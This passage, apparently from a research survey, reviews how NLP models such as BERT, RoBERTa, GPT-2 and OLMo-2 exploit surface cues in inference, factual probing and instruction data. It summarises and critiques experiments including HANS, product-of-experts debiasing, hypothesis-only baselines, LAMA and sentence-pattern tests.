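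HANS has 30,000 pairs, which a program generated from templates. The rule gives the right answer for half of them, so a model that always follows it scores 50%.

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. BERT was the best of them, with about 84% accuracy on MNLI. All four were almost always right when the rule was right, but their accuracy was below 10% in most cases when it was wrong. BERT scored 0% on pairs like "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", but 49% on clauses that begin with "if".

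A score near zero is more informative here than one near 50%, because a model that guessed would be right about half the time. These models were consistently wrong in the direction the rule predicts. Crowd workers found some of the sentences hard, averaging 76%, but they did about equally well whether the rule gave the right answer (75%) or the wrong one (77%), so they weren't following it.

Training on MNLI encourages a model to learn the rule, because the rule is right for 89% of the training pairs it applies to (2,158 pairs support it and 261 contradict it). About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning a second rule about negation while keeping the first.

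To give the models more counterexamples, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training set, increasing its size by about 8%. Most of the models then did very well on HANS. BERT's accuracy on MNLI barely changed (84.4% compared with 84.1%), but two of the older models lost 3 and 6 points on MNLI.

The additions could also teach a new shortcut. In one experiment, the researchers included passive sentences that don't entail their hypotheses but left out those that do. BERT then got 0% on the kind they had left out, apparently because it had learned that a passive premise never entails its hypothesis.

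Models trained on the same counterexamples can still score differently on HANS. In *UNMASK*, BERT scored about 52% and RoBERTa about 74% after training on MNLI alone. RoBERTa's longer pre-training probably helped it learn more from the few counterexamples in MNLI.

### Letting a weak model absorb the cue

Another remedy leaves the data alone and changes the training. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a weak model that can see only the cue, such as how many words the sentences share. They then train the main model together with it. For each example, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each label and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

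p̂ = softmax(log *p* + log *b*)

Here *p* contains the main model's probabilities, *b* the weak model's, and p̂ the combined ones. Training adjusts only the main model, to make p̂ as accurate as possible. At test time, predictions come from the main model alone.

Suppose the sentences share all their words, and the weak model gives entailment a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each. The main model hasn't learned anything yet and gives each label 1/3. The combined probabilities are then 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The size of the correction that training makes to the main model's score for the right label is 1 minus the combined probability of that label:

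- If the right label is entailment, the correction is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Without the weak model, it would be 1 − 0.33 = 0.67.
- If the right label is neutral, the correction is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, compared with 0.67 without the weak model.

The main model therefore learns little from examples that the cue already explains and a lot from those that contradict it. CoRE, the relation extraction method that subtracts a names-only prediction, has a similar aim but works on a model that has already been trained.

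Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, for a given label, the cue is independent of the rest of the example. Clark and colleagues tested a case where this is false by putting an artificial cue at the start of each hypothesis and a second mark at the end that showed whether the cue was reliable. When the mark showed that it wasn't, the main model learned to cancel out the weak model's expected answer. Tested alone on data where the cue was random, the main model was biased against the label that the cue suggested, giving it an average probability of only 22.5%, when an unbiased model would give it 33%.

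To fix this, they let the main model decide how far to trust the weak one:

p̂ = softmax(log *p* + *g*(*x*) log *b*)

The number *g*(*x*) depends on the example and can't be negative. In the artificial test, it was close to 0 when the mark showed that the cue was unreliable and about 1.9 otherwise. The main model's average for the suggested label rose to 34.5%. On real data, the model sometimes set *g* to 0 everywhere and learned the cue anyway, so the researchers added a penalty to discourage that.

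The best versions gained 12 points on a test of questions about images, and 6 and 9 points on two tests of questions about texts. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the test sets to choose the strength of the penalty, as they had no separate data with a similar shift.

More recent results in *UNMASK* are mixed. A variant of the method raised BERT's score on HANS from about 52% to 65% and lowered its MNLI score by at most 1.2 points. For comparison, a model that always follows the word-overlap rule scores 50% on HANS. RoBERTa gained only 4 points. On a different task, detecting toxic comments, a simpler method did better. It retrains only the network's last layer, on data in which each cue occurs equally often with every label. Ensemble training also requires developers to know the cue in advance or have some way of finding it.

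### Whether full models ignore the premise

As with the taggers, a good score on part of the input doesn't show that a model given the full input relies on that part. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) state this objection in the title of their paper, *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*.

Srikanth and Rudinger trained one RoBERTa model only on SNLI's hypotheses, and it was right 70% of the time, compared with 91% for a model trained on whole pairs. They then picked examples that either the hypothesis-only model or a model that ignores word order had answered correctly. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For instance, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" was originally paired with a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. The new premise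 put her on an ox in the Sahara, which entails it.

The table gives the full model's accuracy on 300 rewritten SNLI pairs, 50 for each change of label.

| Original label | New label | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76 |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76 |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42 |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78 |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90 |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78 |

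RoBERTa's accuracy was also about 75% on another 300 examples from a related task, in which a third sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. A model that used only the hypothesis would have kept its old answer and got almost all of these wrong, so RoBERTa clearly uses the premise.

But the title overstates the results. Srikanth and Rudinger say that accuracy was consistently above 70%, which isn't true of the change from neutral to entailment. Hypotheses written to be neutral often contain an added reason or detail, and the model may have kept treating such details as a sign of neutrality even when the new premise confirmed them. The average accuracy over all six rows is 73%, well below the 91% on ordinary pairs. Harder sentences may explain some of that gap, but the clues in the hypothesis could easily explain part of it.

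Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, tested more models and datasets with a change that is easier to make. They replaced the premise with one from a random other example, which almost always makes the correct label neutral. They then counted how often the model's answer changed, using only cases where it had first answered entailment or contradiction. A low rate means the model often gave the same answer even when the premise was about something else.

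| Model | RTE (%) | MNLI (%) | SQuAD 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 100.0 | 64.3 | 98.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 100.0 | 69.8 | 98.2 |
| DeBERTa-large | 100.0 | 68.6 | 98.0 |
| T5-large | 100.0 | 71.5 | 99.5 |

(RTE is a smaller NLI dataset. For SQuAD, the researchers swapped parts of question-and-passage pairs.)

On MNLI, all four models kept between 28% and 36% of these answers without the relevant premise, which is direct evidence that they use clues in the hypothesis. On SQuAD they hardly ever kept their answers, even though models that saw only part of the input did well there too. A strong partial-input score is therefore a poor guide to whether a full model relies on the same clues, which varies by dataset.

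A model that follows HANS's word-overlap rule would pass the swap test, because a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis. Elazar and colleagues also had to leave out SNLI, the dataset Srikanth and Rudinger used, because its captions are so alike that only 70% of the swapped pairs were really neutral. The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to.

Elazar and colleagues also tested GPT-3, which changed 92.9% of its answers on MNLI when its prompt contained instructions but no examples. The figure fell to 66.0% with one set of worked examples and 62.0% with three. Ordinary accuracy improved, however, so developers who looked only at accuracy would have added the examples. The examples may have taught GPT-3 MNLI's clues along with the task. The researchers also suggest that it had memorised some of the benchmark.

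Training T5-large on swapped pairs labeled neutral raised its score on MNLI from 71.5% to 99.7% without lowering its accuracy. Putting such pairs in GPT-3's prompt raised its score by about 10 points but lowered its accuracy by 11.

### When the partial-input model fails

A low score for a partial-input model doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts either. Feng and colleagues showed this with an artificial version of SNLI. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, so that only the combination gave the label. For example, A with B meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction, and A with D meant neutral. A model that sees both sentences can get every answer right from the code words alone, but a partial-input model sees only one of them, which doesn't help it predict the label.

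HANS's word-overlap rule is a natural example of this, since the hypothesis alone doesn't show whether its words also occur in the premise. Feng and colleagues found a subtler example in SNLI. Their hypothesis-only BERT was 70.1% accurate. Adding the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, a gain equal to about 15% of the examples the first version got wrong. With the whole premise, accuracy was 88.3%.

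In one example, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". With that word, the model correctly predicted "contradiction", probably because children in the training captions usually smile at cameras. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the word looks useless to people. That seems a little strict, since most people would guess that a boy facing a camera is smiling, though they would still need to read the premise to know.

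### Testing whether a model uses a cue

These experiments support three different claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- **The cue predicts the label.** Counting is enough to show this, as with "Nobody" in SNLI.
- **A restricted model can use the cue.** Hypothesis-only classifiers show this, as do the context-only taggers for names.
- **The full model does use the cue.** To show this, researchers have to change the cue in the full input and see whether the model's answer changes.

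*UNMASK* (2026) automates the counting and the changes. Its authors, Ravuru and Srivastava, applied it to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of Python code that is true or false for any pair of sentences, such as whether the hypothesis contains "not", "never" or a similar word.
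2. The system repairs faulty code and merges patterns that are nearly the same.
3. It tests whether each pattern goes with a particular label in one part of the data, then repeats the test on another part.
4. It looks at training examples that contain the cue but have a different label, and checks whether the classifier predicts the cue's usual label there more often than when the cue is absent.
5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the cue has gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the relation between the sentences is the same.
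6. The system compares the classifier's probability for the cue's label before and after the rewrite. The classifier counts as using the cue if the average drop is statistically significant and larger than a set minimum.

The language model generated 625 candidate patterns for MNLI. Merging and repairs reduced these to 172, and the statistical tests and a final ranking left ten. The last step confirmed nine of the ten for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same result in all three training runs.

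The table lists seven of the ten cues. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label when the cue is present with the odds when it is absent. For the cue in the last row, 83% of the pairs that contain it are contradictions, so the odds are about 4.9 to 1. About a third of all pairs are contradictions, which gives odds of about 0.5 to 1, so the ratio is about 10. The drops appear to be for BERT.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Share of the label's examples (%) | Drop in probability (points) | Confirmed for |
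|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 88.5 | 15.0 | Both |
| More than half the words shared | Entailment | 3.2 | 38.7 | 13.2 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 9.1 | 11.1 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 31.6 | 7.9 | Both |
| "All" or similar in one sentence, "none" or similar in the other | Contradiction | 8.1 | 1.6 | 10.1 | BERT |
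| "And" or "but" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | 2.0 | 6.7 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 1.0 | 7.4 | Neither |

The system rediscovered the word-overlap and negation cues without hints from people. It also found three cues that BERT uses and RoBERTa apparently doesn't. Counting words in the dataset could not have revealed this difference, because both models were trained on the same examples.

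Ravuru and Srivastava also conclude from the last row that a strong link in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. The principle is right, but this cue is a weak example. Removing the cue lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, more than removing one of the cues they confirmed for BERT. It occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to detect a real effect.

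The size of the drops is also uncertain. When several cues occur in the same pair, the system removes them together, so each figure is an upper limit on the effect of that cue alone. Removing shared words requires paraphrasing, which can make the inference harder for any model. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 6 had changed the correct label, which could lower the average probability by up to 6 points even for a model that ignored the cue. Label changes alone can't explain the drops of 11 to 15 points, but the smallest drops are less certain.

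The researchers also ran the system on film reviews, where words like "superb" and "terrible" strongly predict whether a review is positive. None of the 13 cues they could test passed the last step, and the average drops were below 1 point. They regard this as the correct result, since such words express what the task measures. BERT may still use these words. A rewrite has to keep the review positive, so it will often replace "superb" with something equally positive, and a model that relies on positive words in general would hardly change its answer.

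Similar tests are starting to appear for language models used as judges. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests judges that must find the error in a record of an AI agent's work. It moves one cue to another place in the record and leaves the error where it was, so only the cue can explain a change in the judge's answer. It also measures the judge's accuracy after the move, because a judge that needs the cue may miss the error even if it doesn't point to the cue's new location.

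## Factual questions answered from their wording

When a model completes the sentence "Steve Jobs was born in ___", the input doesn't contain the answer. The model may have learned the fact in training, but it can also predict the right answer from the rest of the sentence or from how the name looks, and a correct answer gets the same score either way.

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced LAMA, the best-known test of this kind, in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). One part covers 41 relations from Wikidata, such as place of birth. Each relation has one hand-written sentence with a gap for a single-word answer. They count a fact as known if the model fills the gap correctly. By this standard, BERT-large did about as well as a database that a relation extraction program had built from texts stating the facts. Petroni and colleagues argued that other sentences might draw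 out more facts, so a LAMA score is a lower bound on what a model knows.

### Predictions with the subject hidden

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested how much BERT-large's answers depend on the subject. For each relation, such as "___ was born in ___", they hid both the name and the answer and recorded the probability of each possible answer. They then compared these probabilities with the model's predictions when the name was included. In more than half of the relations, the correlation was above 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect match. They call this "guided guessing", because the rest of the sentence suggests a range of likely answers and the name only moderately influences the choice.

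Such a match could also come from a model answering correctly, if the correct answers had the same distribution. If many of the people in a test were born in London, a model that gave every birthplace correctly would also answer "London" often. Cao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on a new test, WIKI-UNI, which has the same 41 relations but uses each answer to a relation equally often. The figures are averages over the relations.

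| Share (%) | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with the most common correct answer | 22.0 | 1.7 |
| Facts with one of the five most common correct answers | 48.0 | 7.8 |
| BERT's predictions that are among its five favourites | 57.9 | 52.2 |
| BERT's predictions that are correct | 30.4 | 16.5 |

BERT's five most frequent answers make up about half of its predictions on both tests. On WIKI-UNI, no five answers can be correct for more than about 8% of the facts, so at least 44% of BERT's predictions must be wrong answers from those five, which is more than half of its errors.

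Using sentences that score higher can make the problem worse. For the relation "work location", the model gets 11.0% of LAMA's facts right with the hand-written sentence "X used to work in Y" and 40.3% with "X was born in Y". The second sentence is about birthplace, but when the name is hidden, the predictions it produces are much closer to the distribution of LAMA's correct answers. A higher score may therefore reflect how well the sentence matches that distribution, which undermines the argument that LAMA gives a lower bound on what the model knows.

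Worked examples have a similar effect. When Cao and colleagues put ten other facts of the same kind before each sentence, BERT's score rose from 30.4% to 36.2%. The examples mostly taught BERT what type of answer to give, such as a city. They hardly helped it choose among candidates of the right type, where the correct answer rose in the ranking for 33% of the facts and fell for 31%.

Cao and colleagues reasonably conclude that models like BERT aren't reliable sources of facts, but their results don't show that BERT stores no facts. A program that always gave the most common answer would get 22.0% on LAMA and 1.7% on WIKI-UNI. BERT scores 8 points higher on the first and 15 on the second, so the names must contribute something. BERT's drop from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI may also be partly because a test that uses all answers equally often contains more obscure places, which appear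 less often in BERT's training text.

### French names and French speakers

The opposite shortcut relies on the name rather than the wording of the sentence. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) asked BERT for the native language of five French-speaking actors. It answered "French" for Jean Marais, but "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, "Spanish" for Sylvia Lopez, "Albanian" for Orane Demazis and "English" for Annick Alane. The four errors make the correct answer for Marais look less like knowledge, since BERT could have guessed it from Jean, a typical French name.

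To measure how much such names help, Poerner and colleagues removed two kinds of question from LAMA:

- **Questions whose answer is in the name.** "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___" needs no knowledge of cars. This filter removes 12% of all questions, including 81% of those about manufacturers.
- **Questions about people whose names suggest the answer.** The researchers had BERT complete "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", and did the same for "Marais". If the correct answer was among the top three for either name, they removed the question. This filter applies only to relations such as native language, nationality and place of birth. It removes 58% of the questions about native languages.

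The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the relations.

| Model | All questions | Without answers in the name | Without either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.2 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| BERT-large | 30.6 | 24.6 | 23.0 |
| E-BERT, name replaced | 29.1 | 29.2 | 28.2 |

The last model is a version of BERT-base that receives a single vector for the person or thing, computed from Wikipedia's text and links, in place of the letters of the name. Its score hardly changes on the remaining questions, so they can't be much harder in general. BERT does worse on them because the names no longer help it.

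Most of the drop comes from questions like the Fiat one. French-sounding names account for only 2.1 points for BERT-base and 1.6 for BERT-large. However, the second filter affects only a few relations, so averaging over all relations understates its effect on those few.

The filters also remove questions that BERT may have answered using facts learned in training. For example, it may have learned that Jean Marais spoke French, even though his name also suggests the answer. The lower scores are therefore a conservative estimate of how often BERT can answer without a helpful name, and the size of the drop doesn't measure how many of its correct answers were guesses based on names.

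BERT also has no way to decline to answer. A person who had to name Daniel Ceccaldi's native language without knowing anything about him might sensibly guess "Italian". The mistake is partly in the scoring, which counts a good guess as knowledge. Wang and Song found that two recent models declined to answer when a text didn't contain the facts they were asked for.

### Separating memory from guesswork

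Both shortcuts also occur in models that continue a text. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Other researchers had used these facts to work out where the model stores its knowledge. Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 of the answers (42%) probably relied on cues such as the form of a name, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised.

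A model may not use a cue that appears in the question, so the researchers also tested GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models on invented people. They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five different wordings of the question. Each model produced more than 8,000 confident answers that they could attribute to a single kind of cue. The models can't have memorised facts about people who don't exist, so these answers must have come from the name or the wording.

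Confidence and consistency are therefore poor evidence that a model has recalled a fact. Saynova and colleagues also found that some middle layers were important when a model recalled a fact, while later layers were critical when it guessed or relied on a cue.

### Sentence patterns

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) looked for a less obvious cue, the grammar of the question. They defined a sentence pattern as a sequence of parts of speech, so the pattern of "Where is Paris located?" is adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. If most training questions with this pattern are about countries, a model might learn to answer any such question with a country.

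A model reportedly still answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern as a real question but no meaning.

To study this under controlled conditions, the researchers made a training set of 21,606 examples from Wikidata facts. Each subject area, such as countries or genres, had its own sentence pattern. They then tested five versions of each sentence. The table shows the versions of the Paris question and of the training sentence about countries, which the model has to complete with "France".

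| Version | Paris question | Sentence in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Trained wording | Where is Paris located? | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with |
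| Nonsense | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and |

The first four versions are meant to keep the pattern, while the paraphrase changes it but keeps the meaning. Shaib and colleagues also worded each fact with sentences from another subject area. For example, they asked for a place's country with the sentence used in training only to ask for a genre.

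They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on this data. The table shows the share of correct answers for the versions already trained to follow instructions.

| Model and source of the sentence | Trained wording | Synonyms | Antonyms | Nonsense | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, same subject area | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 1B, another subject area | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
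| 7B, same subject area | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 7B, another subject area | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 13B, same subject area | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| 13B, another subject area | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The 13-billion-parameter model gets 94% of the facts right with the trained wording and 93% with antonyms, but only 40% when the trained wording comes from another subject area. Larger models are no more robust to this change. The versions of OLMo-2 without instruction training give similar results.

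### Grammar or particular words?

Shaib and colleagues conclude that grammar can override meaning, mainly because models score as well with antonyms as with synonyms. The example makes this doubtful, because to "lack a superficial detachment" is a double negative and, if it means anything, means roughly the same as having an association. A model that understood the sentence could still answer "France".

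They also note that the 13B model loses less with antonyms (0.37) than with synonyms (0.51) when the sentence comes from another subject area. They suggest that the model relies more on grammar when the meaning is unclear. But if that were so, a change of pattern should cause a larger loss with antonyms than with synonyms.

The nonsense sentences are a better test because they keep the parts of speech but remove the meaning. The models complete only 13% to 24% of them correctly, and do no better when the pattern comes from the right subject area than when it comes from another. This is hard to reconcile with a shortcut based on parts of speech alone, because a model using one should do well on both antonyms and nonsense by the researchers' criteria. The models may instead have learned particular words, including small ones like "is" and "a", which the synonym and antonym versions share with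 the trained wording.

In the MIT news article *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, Zewe reports that models often gave the correct answer even to complete nonsense, but the scores in the table don't support "often".

Shaib and colleagues also created the link between wording and subject area themselves, so the experiment shows that models can learn such a link, not how common it is in ordinary training data. They deliberately made the sentences vague, avoiding hints such as "is located in". The meaning of "Ontario has an association with ___" therefore doesn't show whether the answer should be Canada or Toronto. In training, only the wording indicated which relation was intended.

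Some of the errors look reasonable in this light. Given Catalonia and the sentence for "instance of", OLMo-2-7B answered "province" and not "Spain" because it had learned to complete that sentence with a kind of thing. A harder test would state the relation, as in "the country that contains Ontario is", but with a pattern used only for capitals in training. The meaning and the pattern would then lead to different answers.

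### Why "France" may just follow "Paris"

OLMo-2's scores fall by about half when the sentence comes from another subject area, even though the pair of names, such as "Paris" and "France", stays the same. Shaib and colleagues argue that a model answering "France" only because it has so often seen the two names together would do well whichever subject area the sentence came from.

The reply works only for the ordinary sentences, where association alone can't explain a fall from 0.94 to 0.40. In the nonsense sentences, subject area makes little difference, as we would expect if the few correct answers came from association. So "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is a poor illustration of the main result.

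### Instructions from real training data

Shaib and colleagues then tested models on FlanV2, a collection of instruction data made by inserting examples from existing datasets into a fixed set of sentence templates. They couldn't control which templates went with which subject, so for each example they identified the original templates that led a model to the right answer. They treated these templates as familiar and the others as coming from another subject area, then reworded both groups.

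The table shows results for Sentiment140, a task in which the model classifies tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The first number in each cell is the score for rewordings of familiar sentences, and the second is the score for rewordings of unfamiliar ones.

| Model | Synonyms | Antonyms | Nonsense | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.59 → 0.24 |
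| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.22 | 0.83 → 0.56 | 0.50 → 0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.25 → 0.44 | 0.88 → 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.57 |

Most scores fall from the first number to the second, which Shaib and colleagues take as a sign of the shortcut. But the way they divided the wordings makes a fall likely even without the shortcut. If GPT-4o misjudges a tweet with one wording, it will probably misjudge it with synonyms of that wording too, whatever the reason. The comparison shows that the models are sensitive to wording, but not that they link sentence patterns to subjects.

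Some of the scores are also odd. Llama-4-Maverick does much better with nonsense than with synonyms of familiar wordings, and so does GPT-4o on a version of the SNLI inference task, where it scores 0.89 with nonsense and 0.44 with synonyms. All four of Llama-4-Maverick's scores for familiar wordings are close to multiples of one sixth, so they may come from very few cases.

A garbled instruction may not matter much in these tasks. In the published examples with antonyms, the prompt still contains the tweet and the three possible labels, so a reader could guess the task. This might also explain why Llama-4-Maverick's scores on the inference task barely change between the two groups of wordings (0.84 and 0.81 with synonyms). Shaib and colleagues suggest that the model memorised the examples.

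One of the published answers is better evidence that a model can answer a familiar question instead of the one it was asked. When asked "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?", GPT-4o-mini replied that the attitude was positive. It seems to have ignored "not", though a person might also have taken the word for a mistake.

Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they can't confirm that these models were trained on FlanV2. OLMo-2-7B is the only model in the table known to have been trained on it, and it scores just 0.15 with nonsense. Shaib and colleagues also report that the wording of a harmful request can affect whether a model refuses it.

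### Related findings from 2026

No one seems to have repeated these experiments on models from 2026. Shaib and colleagues also didn't test reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Two newer papers deal with related problems.

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) studies Tülu 3, whose training data Shaib and colleagues also used. The model often adds "I hope it is correct" when it answers a two-part maths problem. The researchers trained models on different mixtures of examples with and without the phrase. Models trained only on examples without it never used it, and for the others, its frequency depended on the mixture. Because the researchers changed the training data directly, their results are stronger evidence than those from FlanV2 that models pick up accidental links from real instruction data. However, this link affects only whether the phrase appears, not whether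 the answer is right.

*CausalFlip* (2026), a test of judgements about cause and effect, pairs similar questions that have different answers, so that a model can't succeed by matching a question to one it has seen. Models might still exploit the phrasing, so the test adds a second set of phrasings and uses both sets equally often. Shaib and colleagues similarly recommend that training data include a variety of sentence patterns in every subject area.

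## What the cases share and where they differ

In each of the seven cases so far, the answer should rest on one kind of evidence, but a simpler cue often gives the same answer. The table gives one representative result per case, or two where hiding and swapping tested different things. The last column separates tests that show a model used the cue from tests that show only that the cue was available.

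| Case | Intended evidence | Cue that can replace it | Test | Size of the effect | Use or availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news text | The name and its sentence | The word alone | Hide the word or its context | BERT's F1: 92.5 with both, 80.3 with the word, 51.6 with the context | Availability |
| Replaced names | The name and its sentence | Familiar names | Swap names, keep sentences | BERT's F1 for persons: 99.1 with common American names, 89.8 with Vietnamese ones | Use |
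| Ambiguous names | The sentence | The name's usual type | Make name and sentence conflict | BERT-large's F1: 98.5 on easy sentences, 75.6 on conflicting ones | Use |
| Rare surnames | Any sign that a person is meant | Resemblance to the name of a thing | Put rare and common names in the same texts | GPT-4o's recall: 98% for common names, 10% for mineral-like ones | Use, but the texts often leave the type open |
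| Relations | Which two entities the sentence links | A phrase for the relation and suitable entity types | Mark the wrong pair | RoBERTa's accuracy: 82.9% on true pairs, 65.3% on false ones | Use |
| Inference | Premise and hypothesis | Words in the hypothesis | Hide the premise, or swap it | 67.0% right on SNLI without the premise; 28–36% of answers kept on MNLI after a swap | Availability from hiding, use from swapping |
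| Facts | Knowledge of the subject | The question's wording or the look of the name | Even out the correct answers | BERT-large's accuracy: 30.4% before, 16.5% after | Use, in part |

The sizes of these effects are not comparable, because some are measured in F1 and others in accuracy or recall. For ambiguous names and relations, the researchers also chose sentences that an existing system got wrong or probably got wrong.

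Unlike a shape's position in the experiment with stars and moons, the cues in this table are relevant to the answer, and a competent reader uses all of them. In NER, models usually rely too much on the name; in relation extraction, often on the surrounding phrase; and in inference, on one of the two sentences.

The remaining evidence would have been enough for the city of Obama and for Clara Weiss's date of birth, but not for Adomite.

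### A rule against informative words

If good readers use these cues too, a cue isn't a shortcut just because a model uses it. Researchers disagree about what else would make it one.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues take the strictest position in *Competency Problems* (2021). They argue that no single word should give any information about the label in a task that requires understanding language. If there are three labels, each should occur with a given word a third of the time. By this rule, even the link between "amazing" and a positive film review is spurious, because "amazing" also occurs in negated and sarcastic sentences, and a competent speaker wouldn't judge a review by that word alone.

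To find words that break the rule, they use a standard statistic:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a particular label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word told us nothing. Suppose a word occurs in 100 examples of a three-way task, and 50 of them have the same label:

z = (0.5 − 0.333) / √(0.333 × 0.667 / 100) ≈ 0.167 / 0.047 ≈ 3.5

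This would be strong evidence of a link for one word chosen in advance, since chance produces a value this high about once in 5,000 tries. But SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so five or six of them would reach 3.5 by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide their significance level of 0.01 by the number of words, which raises the cut-off to nearly 5. A word that has the same label half the time must then occur about 200 times to reach the cut-off, while a word that occurs 10,000 times reaches it with the same label only about 36% of the time.

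The statistic ranks words differently from the shares that Poliak and colleagues calculated. By share, "Nobody" is a stronger sign of contradiction than "sleeping", but "sleeping" has a higher z (about 12, against 10) because it occurred twice as often. Very common words can also score high. In SNLI, "for" and "to" are the two words most strongly linked to the neutral label.

To see whether models learn such weak links, Gardner and colleagues gave single words to an SNLI-trained ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. The model gave the entailment label a probability 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. The differences for contradiction and neutral were 12.5 and 7.9 points. Because one-word inputs are so unnatural, this test shows what the model associates with a word but gives little evidence of how much the word matters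 in a full sentence.

The rule is easier to accept as advice on building tests than as a description of what models should ignore. Gardner and colleagues grant that the word "amazing" is useful to anyone who just wants to sort reviews, but they object to it as a cue in a test of whether a machine understands how people express opinions.

### Informative or unreliable

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that a word can be informative without being unreliable. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive reviews. Some reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the opinion, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

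He makes the argument precise with a small artificial grammar. It produces reviews of pizza and sushi, and a number α between −1 and 1 sets how strongly the food goes with the opinion:

- positive about pizza, or negative about sushi: probability (1 + α)/4 each
- negative about pizza, or positive about sushi: probability (1 − α)/4 each

With α = 0.6, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, so 80% of the pizza reviews are positive. Among people with other tastes, α might be −0.6, and a model that had learned to predict a positive review from "pizza" would be wrong 80% of the time. Setting α to 0 in the training data removes this link, but "delicious" still predicts a positive review because the word expresses approval.

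The reverse can also happen. Suppose half of the positive reviews say "is great" and half say "isn't disappointing", while half of the negative ones say "is disappointing" and half say "isn't great". No single word predicts the label, so the data satisfy Gardner and colleagues' rule. Yet removing the negation from a review that contains one reverses its meaning. Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task. It helps to know that word frequencies tend to change from one kind of text to another, while word meanings mostly stay the same.

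Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define what a model should do about a property that ought not to matter. Let Z be that property, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

For example, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" shouldn't change a model's estimate of the writer's opinion. The definition doesn't help with choosing Z, which remains a judgement about the task. Veitch and colleagues also prove that a model with this property can lose information that would be useful in every kind of text if Z affects parts of the text that bear on the label.

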